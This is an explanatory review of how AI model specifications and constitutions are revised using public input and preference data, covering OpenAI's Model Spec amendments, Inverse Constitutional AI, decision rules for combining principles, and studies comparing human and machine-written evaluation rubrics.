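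The refusal may still have been right. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes the example of a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate but may not tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant ranking four answers to the father would have little reason to think of this, because he is asking on his own behalf.

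The reports don't record who argued for what in the review. OpenAI says that, for the Spec in general, anyone at the company can propose or comment on changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording. Participants in the public exercise had no vote at this stage.

### Tracing the amendments

The first update after the exercise came on 12 September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits "a Collective Alignment process" with several improvements to the parts of the Spec on the limits of what a model may do and on truth and objectivity, but it doesn't list the improvements there.

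The October 2025 version contains the political wording almost exactly as OwnYourAI reported it. The change clarified a rule at the top authority level, where OpenAI had said public input was least likely to change anything. The same version still bars erotica outside scientific, artistic and similar contexts, though OpenAI says it is exploring ways to allow it for adults. OpenAI also says that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out in May 2024, so the 2025 participants were repeating a request it had already received.

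One other passage in the October version may have come from the exercise. It is an example in which a user asks for a short paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and a refusal counts as a violation. The example fits the disagreement over criticism of pseudoscience, but the release notes don't connect the two.

Later changes are harder to trace to collective alignment. OpenAI doesn't mention it in the release notes for the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, or in the note for 29 October 2026, which Releasebot reproduces in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. In the 29 October revision, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, adjusted some default behaviours and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts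 and found them similar in philosophy and practice, although OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages.

### Participants never saw the final wording

OpenAI lists as a limitation that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. It says the only way to know would be to ask people about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

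This gap also existed in the 2023 project, but it is wider here. In 2023 people voted on sentences that resembled the final principles, whereas in 2025 they ranked answers and somebody else inferred the rules. A person who prefers a speech supporting Candidate X to a refusal has not necessarily endorsed a rule that allows such speeches for every candidate, because they may have liked the speech for its writing or its support of Candidate X.

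OpenAI's researchers could have shown the original participants the amended rules and asked about them. For a later study, they persuaded 685 of those participants to come back and rank more answers, and they could have added a few questions then.

### The 2026 sequel

That later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the same project's data to build a rubric for each prompt from the criteria that people had scored and written. It used the rubrics to score existing models and reported no amendments to the Spec.

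Each participant rated six prepared criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could then write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw. Language models removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory (such as "be neutral and take a position on one side") or too subjective to apply. The researchers published the remaining criteria, about 15,000 for 986 prompts, as CoVal-full, without correcting typos.

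In CoVal-full, an answer's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{i \in M} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4},$$

where $M$ is the set of criteria that the answer meets, $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable score. About 16 people saw each prompt. A prepared criterion that all 16 rated therefore counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating, because $16^{1/4} = 2$ and $1^{1/4} = 1$. Giving more weight to a rating that more people share is reasonable. But participants' own criteria had only one rater because the study showed them to nobody else, so the design favoured whatever OpenAI had thought of first. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the prepared criteria may have anchored what people wrote.

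A second version, CoVal-core, is closer to a curated constitution. Models, with human review, rewrote every criterion so that meeting it was desirable, merged redundant ones, and tried to pick up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. The published examples show that this process changed what some criteria required. For the manager who didn't want to hire women, one criterion in the full version was that the model should "avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes", but in the core version it must "challenge" them. An answer that explains discrimination law without mentioning stereotypes would meet only the first requirement. The editors may have merged in another criterion, which called for examples of successful women to dispel old ideas.

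In the full version, one criterion for the polygyny prompt was that the answer should explicitly assess the effects on gender equality, including benefits and harms for women. In the core version, the answer need only mention how polygyny affects gender equality. The core version also omits two other criteria, one for including relevant Islamic context and one for avoiding religious commentary unless the user wanted it. Omitting both avoids a contradiction but also hides that people disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they released the full version alongside it.

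They tested both versions on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, made up of the 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Each person ranked three answers: the one the original participants liked best, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. For both versions, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The full version matched the combined ranking of everyone who saw a prompt on 75% of pairs, and the core version matched it on 76%.

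So cutting about 15 criteria to four barely reduced how well they predicted the average preference, at least on these answers, which is useful for anyone who wants a list short enough to read. The result doesn't show what the human reviewers contributed, because the researchers report no core version made by models alone. A test against the average preference also can't detect much of what curation may lose, because a criterion that matters only to a minority does little to predict what most people choose.

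### Claude's comments on Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic used models as commentators on its January 2026 constitution. The main author was Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character. In the document, Anthropic says it gets feedback from current Claude models on its approach and on texts like the constitution, and wants to develop more formal ways of doing this. It also says Claude's disagreement could change the company's decisions, which means the company still makes them.

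Claude commented on Anthropic's constitution rather than proposing a list of principles for people to prune. A comment could have led to a new sentence, a deletion or no change, and the finished text doesn't mark which passages changed in response. The document is therefore evidence that models took part, but not of how much they shaped it.

Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude is trained on it. The Model Spec Ranker's earlier training on preference data raised a similar problem. Claude's specific objections may be more useful than its approval. If Claude objects that two passages contradict each other, people can check this without relying on the model's values.

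### Effects on behaviour

Company reports like these can show that an edit happened and what reason the company gave, but they are much less informative about whether the edit changed a model. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, the company may change either the behaviour or the text. If ChatGPT writes a speech for Candidate X today, it may have been trained towards the amended rule, or the amendment may describe something the model already did.

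OpenAI has also published a set of tests that check models against as many statements in the Spec as possible. It reports that newer models comply better, and believes most of the improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests measure how well a model complies with the current Spec, but not why it complies. A model could do well on the political section because of the new sentence, or because it is generally better at following instructions.

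The timing doesn't help to separate these causes. In the same September 2025 update that included the public's input, OpenAI reorganised the authority levels, added rules for models that act on a user's behalf, and replaced its guidance on refusals with an approach meant to give more helpful answers near safety limits. The new approach to refusals alone could make a model more willing to write a political speech. After the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. A later change in behaviour could therefore come from the wording, the training method or both. Isolating the effect of the wording would require comparing two models trained in the same way on texts that differ only in the amendment, and OpenAI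 reports no such comparison for the changes it adopted.

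## Tests on preference data: extracting, filtering and rewriting principles

Testing a change of wording on preference data takes much less compute than training a model to test it. Researchers take pairs of answers that people have already compared, give an LLM judge a list of principles, and count how many of the people's choices the judge reproduces. They can then change only the list and count again. But the count measures only how well a list predicts past choices, not how a model trained on the list would behave. In most of this research, software also extracts and cleans up the lists without a human editor.

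### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to produce labels. Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, starts with labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them. Its objective is

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n,$$

where $p_o$ stands for the choices people made, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows the list $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, also called reconstruction accuracy. Trying every possible list is out of the question, so the program takes five steps towards a good one.

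1. Generate. A model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and suggests short principles that might explain it. It does this with two different prompts, because a single prompt gave too little variety.
2. Cluster. A second model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts the principles into groups.
3. Sample. The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
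4. Test. A model goes through the pairs and records which answer each principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant.
5. Filter. The program drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply (to fewer than 10% of pairs), ranks the rest and keeps the top few, usually five.

The ranking in step 5 uses a net score, the number of pairs a principle gets right minus the number it gets wrong. Suppose that a principle favours the answer people chose on 40 of 100 pairs, favours the other answer on 15, and is irrelevant to 45. Its coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies, is 55%. Its accuracy on those pairs is 40/55, or 73%, and its net score is 25. As a share of all pairs,

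$$\text{net score} = \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

The score therefore rewards breadth as well as accuracy. A principle that is right on all 12 pairs it applies to has a net score of 12. One that applies to all 100 pairs and is right on only 57 has a net score of 14, so it ranks higher.

Each principle gets its score alone, so the five best principles aren't necessarily the best list of five. The second may make exactly the same right and wrong calls as the first and add nothing. (The program can cluster the top principles again to reduce this problem.)

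Steps 2 to 5 can discard a bad principle but can't improve one. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the program and got the principle "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Because step 3 picks a principle at random from each group, one like this can represent a group of better ones. Henneking and Beger changed the prompt to ask for more general principles and kept the principle closest to the centre of each group. In a second version, they also grouped similar pairs of answers before asking for principles.

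On 500 new pairs from Anthropic's data about harmlessness, accuracy was 60.65% for the original method and 60.55% and 60.75% for the two improved ones, a difference of half a label in each case. The second improved version raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2% on another dataset, but there the researchers had kept only pairs in which one answer was rated much higher than the other. An editor would be right to delete the hot sauce principle, but this kind of tidying seems to have little effect on prediction with realistic data.

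### Results on known rules and human labels

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on small synthetic datasets, where they knew the rules behind the labels. One set followed arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and another followed ordinary ones, such as preferring truthful answers. A third had the same pairs with the labels flipped. They then used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from one part of the data and tested them on another. The table gives average agreement with the labels. In the first column, the judge picked the better answer without any principles.

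| Labels | No principles | Extracted principles |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary rules | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, ordinary rules | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, ordinary rules flipped | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, 65 test pairs | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval flipped, 65 test pairs | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval flipped, 324 test pairs | 34% | 61% |

The synthetic results show that the method can find simple rules, though the researchers tested each list on the same 30 pairs that had produced it. (One of the arbitrary rules was supposedly to prefer green to blue, but the best extracted list asks for blue twice. The best list recovered 29 of the 30 labels, which would be impossible if the ten labels about colour favoured green, so the published description is probably the wrong way round. An editor who trusted it would have "corrected" two accurate principles.)

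On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, the principles slightly reduced agreement. The judge, GPT-4o, could already predict people's preferences well, and adding five short sentences probably made it give less weight to everything else it had learned about them. Ordinary labels are therefore a poor test of a list of principles, since the judge can do well while ignoring the list. The flipped labels avoid this problem because the judge agreed with only 34% of them without the principles. With the principles it agreed with 61%, so it must have been responding to the text.

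But the flipped result is weaker evidence that the list captured people's reasons. If the judge had just reversed its default choices, it would have agreed with about 66% of the labels in the larger test, more than it did using the extracted principles. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can put a model into an "opposite persona", so that it also reverses its choices on subjects the principles don't cover.

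Testing and filtering were the most important steps. When the researchers replaced them with a random choice of principles, agreement fell from 66% to 41% on the smaller flipped set, and also fell on all three synthetic sets. So data can show which plausible-looking principles predict preferences, and an editor who only reads the candidates doesn't have this information.

Findeis and colleagues describe the principles as "easy for non-experts to edit" and advise users to check them for harmful biases, but they report no test of an edited list in their experiments or appendices. People made choices about the output only once, when the researchers picked out principles that looked like biases and measured how common those biases were. The researchers suggest that a modified constitution could be used to produce new labels without a bias, but leave this for future work.

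### One choice, several explanations

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how a label can mislead. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the model apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer answer, it explains that it is there to help, names the two words it doesn't understand, and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

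The annotator's written reason for this choice was about tone. The first answer came across as "a little snarky", and the request for English seemed dismissive, while the second answer was more considerate and open. The annotator did not mention detail, but a model asked to explain the choice could easily suggest that people prefer more complete and detailed answers.

Human editors can't solve this problem just by being careful. As Bell and colleagues note, a person who saw only the two answers and the label might make the same mistake as the model. The editor needs more information, such as the annotator's reasons, which Bell and colleagues' own method gives to the model along with the labels. (A stated reason isn't perfect evidence either, since people sometimes choose first and find a justification afterwards.)

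More pairs help distinguish between two principles only if the principles favor different answers in some of them. Suppose the friendlier answer is also the more detailed one in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose the friendlier answer 70% of the time, whether or not it is more detailed. The principle "choose the friendlier answer" then correctly predicts 70 of the 100 choices. "Choose the more detailed answer" correctly predicts 63 of the 90 where the two principles agree and 3 of the other 10, or 66 in total. In a test set of 65 pairs, the principles would favor different answers in only six or seven, far too few to tell reliably which is right. Yet a model trained to be friendlier could end up quite different from one trained to give more detail.

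Very different lists of principles can fit the same preference data about equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues extracted principles twice from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, using a different model each time. The two lists recovered 65.7% and 66.0% of the labels on new pairs. The first ten principles in one list included expressing understanding of the user's concern, focusing on relationships, and fully embodying a character's traits. The first ten in the other included inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice about cash flow, and suggesting regular maintenance. An editor who received only one of these lists would probably take it for a description of what the participants wanted, and would have no way of knowing about the alternative.

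Some principles won't appear on any extracted list. Bell and colleagues point out that people rarely get to express a preference about something models already do well, or about a danger that seldom comes up. If neither answer in any pair helps with a crime, the labels can't show that people object to such help. An editor who treats the list as complete would leave these principles out, and higher reconstruction accuracy wouldn't reveal the gap.

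### Biases that pass the filter

The filter keeps whatever predicts people's choices, including habits that nobody would want to train into a model. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle favouring the answer with a numbered list, which matched people's choices on 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs to which it applied, 62% of those from Chatbot Arena and 72% of those from PRISM. The principle favouring overly long answers has only a slight edge on Chatbot Arena, but it applies to nearly every pair, so its net score is about 14 per 100 pairs and the filter would keep it. The filter would drop a principle favouring the "more concise and structured" answer, which matched people's choices on only 43% of relevant pairs there and has a net score of about −14.

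An editor who makes the opposite choice should expect reconstruction accuracy to fall. Suppose a list recovers 66 of 100 labels with the principle about length and 63 without it. If the three extra labels come from pairs in which somebody picked a padded answer over a better short one, the edit is meant to lose them. The lower score measures how far the new list departs from what people chose, but not whether the new list is better.

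The lists from AlpacaEval show this conflict. Findeis and colleagues ran the method six times on the ordinary labels and published the lists with the highest, median and lowest accuracy. "Select the response that includes redundant information" came first in both the best and median lists, and the median list also included a principle favoring the answer that is "overly verbose and repetitive". The worst list began with a principle favoring a neutral and informative tone, and a later one favored correct spelling and grammar. Most editors choosing a list by reading alone would probably pick the least accurate one.

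However, the top-ranked principle may have been less predictive than its rank suggests. In a later test on all 648 pairs, which used a smaller model to interpret the principles, an almost identical one ("contains redundant information") applied to only 7% of pairs and was right on 45% of those. It would have failed both of the filter's requirements. The smaller model may have interpreted "redundant" differently, or the principle may have ranked first partly by luck, since each run had only 65 training pairs. An editor who deleted it might therefore have lost no accuracy. For comparison, the best and worst lists differed by only six labels out of 65.

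It's also not always obvious what counts as a bias, since a numbered list that is useful in a recipe would be annoying in a letter of condolence. Findeis and colleagues found that people in two of the three datasets tended to prefer "a definitive stance without nuance", but add that this could be a reaction to chatbots that hedge too much. Results also depend on the source of the labels. A principle favouring neutrality over information was right on 58% of relevant pairs in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena, so it would pass the filter only on PRISM. An editor deciding whether to delete such a principle has to look at the pairs behind it.

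### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles needs a decision rule, because the list doesn't settle what to do when principles conflict. They divide the process into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. For each principle, the annotator votes on each pair of answers, choosing A, B or "not applicable". The executor turns these votes, or the text of the whole list, into one choice.

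Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and has numbered steps and examples, but one step is wrong. A principle about accuracy favours A and has been right on 70% of earlier pairs. Three principles, about detail, numbered steps and examples, favour B and have each been right on 60%. A majority vote picks B, but a priority vote, which follows the applicable principle with the best record, picks A. An LLM judge that reads the list could pick either, and its reasons aren't in the list.

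Clifford and colleagues compared five executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, using six models and 30 principles per list. They ran the comparison with principles from the original method and again after refining them automatically, which they call ICAI+. In ICAI+, a program tests each candidate on up to 100 pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If a candidate's accuracy is only slightly higher, a model rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed, usually by adding a condition or an exception. These are the average accuracies on new pairs.

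| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Combination of many decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Each pair has only two answers, so exactly one of the two methods was right on each of the remaining 26.6%. The judge's 3.8-point lead in accuracy means it was right on about 57% of these disputed pairs. After refinement, the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs, and the judge was right on about 52% of the rest. Choosing between the judge and the vote still changed more than a fifth of the labels, but neither was much more accurate on them.

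The weak results for the single decision tree have a mathematical explanation. A decision tree checks one question at a time, such as "Does the accuracy principle favour A?", and each answer determines the next question. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree which exactly reproduces a majority vote among $d$ principles, for odd $d$, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points, or 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote needs only $2d + 1$, or 59. Small trees are therefore much better at expressing "accuracy comes first, then clarity" than "weigh everything together". Similarly, an editor who adds a few rules of precedence to make a constitution less ambiguous may make it match people's choices less well if those choices depend on many small considerations.

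### Why better principles barely improved prediction

Refinement made the principles look much better. Before refinement, a list for AlpacaEval included principles about more specific hashtags and unnecessary spacing. Afterwards, the list began with "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the typical principle's coverage of new pairs rose from about 17% to about 50%, and its accuracy rose from about 60% to about 62%. However, the LLM judge's accuracy rose by only one point.

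One explanation, which Clifford and colleagues favour, is that the judge had been compensating for the bad principles. When a principle is vague or irrelevant, an LLM judge can fall back on its own idea of a good answer, but a majority vote cannot. The majority vote gained 3.9 points from better principles, more than the judge did, as this explanation predicts. Henneking and Beger's results also suggest that the judge contributes a lot. On the harmlessness data, a list of principles about irrelevant topics such as cats and dogs recovered 56.6% of the labels, only four points fewer than the list extracted from the data.

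Another reason is that the principles overlap. With 30 principles and coverage of 50%, about 15 apply to a typical pair. If each were right 62% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 80% of pairs. The actual figure was 64.6%. The votes must therefore be strongly correlated, and the refined AlpacaEval list shows why. It includes principles that favour complete information, concrete specifics, actionable steps and precise measurements. All four will usually favour the same answer, so when people chose the other one, all four are wrong.

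Individual scores can also be misleading. In one run of the original method, the median principle on the list had an accuracy of 100% on the training data but applied to only 0.4% of the pairs, or two out of 520. On new pairs, the median coverage was zero. Removing principles like this makes a list easier to read and audit but can't improve prediction much, because they rarely applied to any pair.

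Some of the remaining error probably comes from the labels themselves. People disagree about which answer is better and sometimes choose carelessly, so no list of principles could recover every label. A human editor could therefore improve a list considerably and gain only a point or two of reconstruction accuracy, which would be hard to distinguish from chance on a few hundred pairs.

Refinement still has some value. After refinement, simple voting did almost as well as the LLM judge, and anyone can check a vote. If the decision depends more on the text of the principles and less on the judge's unstated preferences, a person who edits the text has more control over the result.

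### Models read the same principle differently

A principle has no effect until a model interprets it. To measure how much interpretations vary, Clifford and colleagues gave all six models the same principles and pairs of answers. When two models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables give that figure for the refined ones.)

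Some of the disagreement is inconsistency within a single model. When the same model reread the original principles, its votes matched its earlier ones only 80.5% of the time, even at the setting that minimizes random variation. The difference between 72.2% and 80.5% is therefore a better estimate of how much the votes depend on which model reads the principles.

Agreement also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, agreed with the others on only about 66% of votes. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80%, about as often as the average model agreed with itself. Much stronger models are now available and may well read short principles more consistently, but a developer might still choose a weak model to label millions of pairs cheaply.

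Refinement slightly reduced agreement on whether a principle applied at all, from 82.8% to 80.9%, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4-nano. Clifford and colleagues think this is because the refined principles are more complex. Adding "except when the prompt requests brevity" makes a principle more precise, but a weaker model may have trouble with the exception.

Findeis and colleagues found a similar effect when they moved a list of principles between companies' models. GPT-4o extracted the list from flipped labels and, using it, recovered 70% of the labels on new pairs. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku recovered 59% and 60% with exactly the same text. Both did far better than they had without the list, so much of the meaning carried over, but they scored about ten points lower than GPT-4o.

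### Automatic alternatives to an editor

Two more recent methods automate larger parts of an editor's job. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of the first step, in which a model explains each choice in one go. It stages a debate between several personas, each offering a different reason for the choice, and then derives principles from the debate. On creative writing and similar tasks, this predicted choices better on average than earlier methods, and LLM annotators preferred the resulting lists. A debate could well have raised tone as an explanation in the "flurk" example, but it can only add possible reasons, not determine which one the annotator had in mind. The LLM annotators' preference is also weak evidence that people would prefer the lists.

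*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to imitating an editor. One model applies the current rules to a batch of documents. A second reviews the mistakes and chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and two others write the new text. The program keeps a change only if the score on that batch improves. The main task was to mark private information in legal, medical and financial documents, where labels are closer to being right or wrong than preferences are. The largest model tested scored 67.3 out of 100 on legal documents, compared with 50.1 for the better of two methods that rewrite the whole prompt. The smallest model often repeated itself, made incorrect edits and tended to add rules rather than make other changes.

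The learned lists had nine rules on average, few enough for a person to review. One medical rule marks subtypes of heart failure in a patient's history as private but leaves general conditions unmarked. A hospital's privacy officer might find this distinction odd and delete the rule, and the score would presumably fall, because the rule was learned to match how people labelled the data. Thareja and colleagues warn that if the score doesn't reflect the real goal, the method may learn rules that improve only the score. They also note that longer lists are harder to audit, but they did not measure how much harder in a user study.

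### What the editor reads and what the model does

People edit the wording of a principle, but the labels depend on how a model votes after reading it. None of these papers measured how often people and models agree on what a principle means. But if models disagree with one another on more than a quarter of votes, they probably don't always interpret a principle as its editor does.

Suppose an editor changes "provides more detailed steps" to "provides enough detail to act on" to discourage padding. If the annotator still votes for the longer answer on 95 of 100 pairs, the edit has improved the document but barely changed the votes. A change that the editor thinks is purely stylistic could also reverse many votes. Running both versions on the same 100 pairs and reading those where the vote changed would reveal either problem. This would take 200 model calls, or about 14 cents at the average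 cost that Clifford and colleagues report.

The editor also needs to know which executor will use the list. Suppose three similar principles about detail favour answer B and two about accuracy favour answer A. Under a majority vote, B wins by three to two. If the editor merges the three into one, A wins by two to one, although the list still expresses the same ideas. Under a priority vote, the merger matters only if it changes which principle has the best record, and an LLM judge might make the same choice either way. Adding principles can also affect a majority vote. On Chatbot Arena, majority voting became less accurate once the list had more than 20 to 30 principles, because weaker ones began to outvote better ones.

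Clifford and colleagues suggest using disagreement to decide what people should review. If two executors choose different answers, or two models read a principle differently, a person can look at that pair and revise the principle. At the disagreement rate they found after refinement, comparing the LLM judge with a majority vote would flag about 86 of 400 pairs, which one person could read in a day or two. This should work well for finding vague principles and missing priorities, but much less well for finding a principle that rewards padding, because models rarely disagree about which of two answers is longer.

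## Comparisons of human and machine criteria in rubrics

Most of the tests on preference data compared one machine-made list with another. Research on rubrics compares human and machine criteria more directly, because researchers can give the same judge the same two answers and change only who wrote the criteria. But a rubric covers a single task, so the results are only a rough guide to general principles. A person who sees that a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to sit may have no similar advantage over a model in deciding how a chatbot should weigh honesty against tact.

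### The gap in RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 hard preference pairs from existing datasets. They kept a pair if the prompt combined many requirements, if the worse answer looked better (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or if the reasoning contained errors that were not visible in the final answer.

For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing either of the answers to be compared. A senior reviewer combined their lists, keeping the criteria they agreed on. An LLM judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the human label.

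| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, and the gap was about 27 points for most models. The low scores without a rubric show how strongly the selection of pairs affects these figures. Reversing every choice DeepSeek-v3.2 made without a rubric would have given it a score of 61.2%, higher than its score with its own rubric.

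Faulty rubrics also misled people. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by a Gemini model. The evaluators had to apply the criteria as written, so the result doesn't show how well they could have repaired faulty ones.

Some of the worst machine rubrics left out the main point. One user asked for Java code to translate database queries from one language to another and "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The annotators wanted the answer to say so and state which cases it covered. The machine rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage, so an answer that admitted its limits failed. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the machine rubric checked the arithmetic on a made-up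 one. An editor could check the wording of every line in that rubric and find no fault, because the problem is a missing criterion.

Extra computation didn't improve the machine rubrics. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Repeated self-revision changed accuracy by at most one point. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria to 85.3% with eight. The comparison is a little unfair because the added human criteria had already passed a review and the added machine criteria had not. Even so, two random human criteria gave higher accuracy than any number of machine criteria tested.

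### Rubric recall and hallucination rate

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists themselves, using two measures:

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{\text{human criteria that a machine criterion matches}}{\text{all human criteria}}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{machine criteria that match no human criterion}}{\text{all machine criteria}}$$

Two criteria match only if essentially the same answers would satisfy both, so "is well organised" doesn't match "uses numbered steps". A model did the matching, and human annotators agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 items.

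For example, a user might ask for a two-hour walking tour for elderly visitors. The human rubric could require that the tour fit into two hours, include rest breaks, avoid steep streets, and pass public toilets. If the machine rubric also has the time limit and the rest breaks, but its other three criteria are five landmarks, some history at each stop, and clear headings, then rubric recall is 50%, because it includes two of the four human criteria. The hallucination rate is 60%, because three of its five criteria are not in the human rubric.

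If an editor deletes the criteria about landmarks and headings, the hallucination rate falls to 1/3, but recall stays at 50%. Adding "avoids steep streets" raises recall to 75%. Deletion can't raise recall, and the five automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues tested had recall of only 26% to 54%, so an editor who only deleted criteria would end up with about half of the experts' criteria at best. The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria that people had curated.

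The hallucination rates were 54% to 76%, but "hallucination" is too harsh a name, because a criterion can be reasonable even if it isn't on the experts' list. For example, it is reasonable to want some history at each stop of a walking tour.

Matching experts' criteria more closely doesn't always improve a judge's choices. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to write rubrics, then trained it further by rewarding rubrics that led a judge to the preferred answer. On RubricBench's instruction-following prompts, the extra training cut recall of the experts' criteria from 47.2% to 39.2%, while the judge's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.0% to 62.1%. General qualities such as accuracy had replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. An editor should restore the Spanish requirement, but a test of the judge's accuracy might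 show no benefit.

RubricBench's annotators wrote their rubrics from scratch instead of editing machine drafts, so the 27-point gap shows how much room the machine rubrics have to improve. Editing might close most of that gap or almost none of it. Some of the gap may also come from review, since each human rubric had two authors and a senior reviewer, while the machine rubrics had no outside check. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison of rubrics for medical notes, has the same imbalance. The clinicians' rubrics had to pass a validation test that the researchers didn't apply to the machine-written ones.

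### RUBAS: revising a machine draft

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) compared machine-written rubrics with a version that people had revised in *RUBAS*. They were training agents, models that act through software tools, to avoid unsafe actions. For each training task, GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric made up mostly of checks that a program can run, such as whether the agent used a forbidden tool.

The researchers took 200 tasks (100 harmful, 50 sensitive and 50 harmless) and corrected GPT-5.1's criteria by hand where they were ambiguous, too permissive, inconsistent or unsuited to the available tools. They then scored eight attempts at each task with both versions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged the eight scores. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two versions' task scores. Weighted by the share of harmless, sensitive and harmful tasks, it comes to

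$$0.25 \times 0.139 + 0.25 \times 0.186 + 0.50 \times 0.067 = 0.115.$$

Rubrics by Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model were slightly further from the revised version, at 0.127 and 0.136. When GPT-5.1 wrote its rubrics five times, the versions differed from one another by 0.120 on average, so the human revision changed scores about as much as asking the model to write the rubrics again. Loye and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.1's rubrics were a suitable basis for large-scale annotation.

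This conclusion may be right, but the comparison favours GPT-5.1 because the researchers made the reference by revising GPT-5.1's draft. The human revisions also generally made the rubrics stricter, whereas the differences between repeated drafts are at least partly random and should matter less over many tasks.

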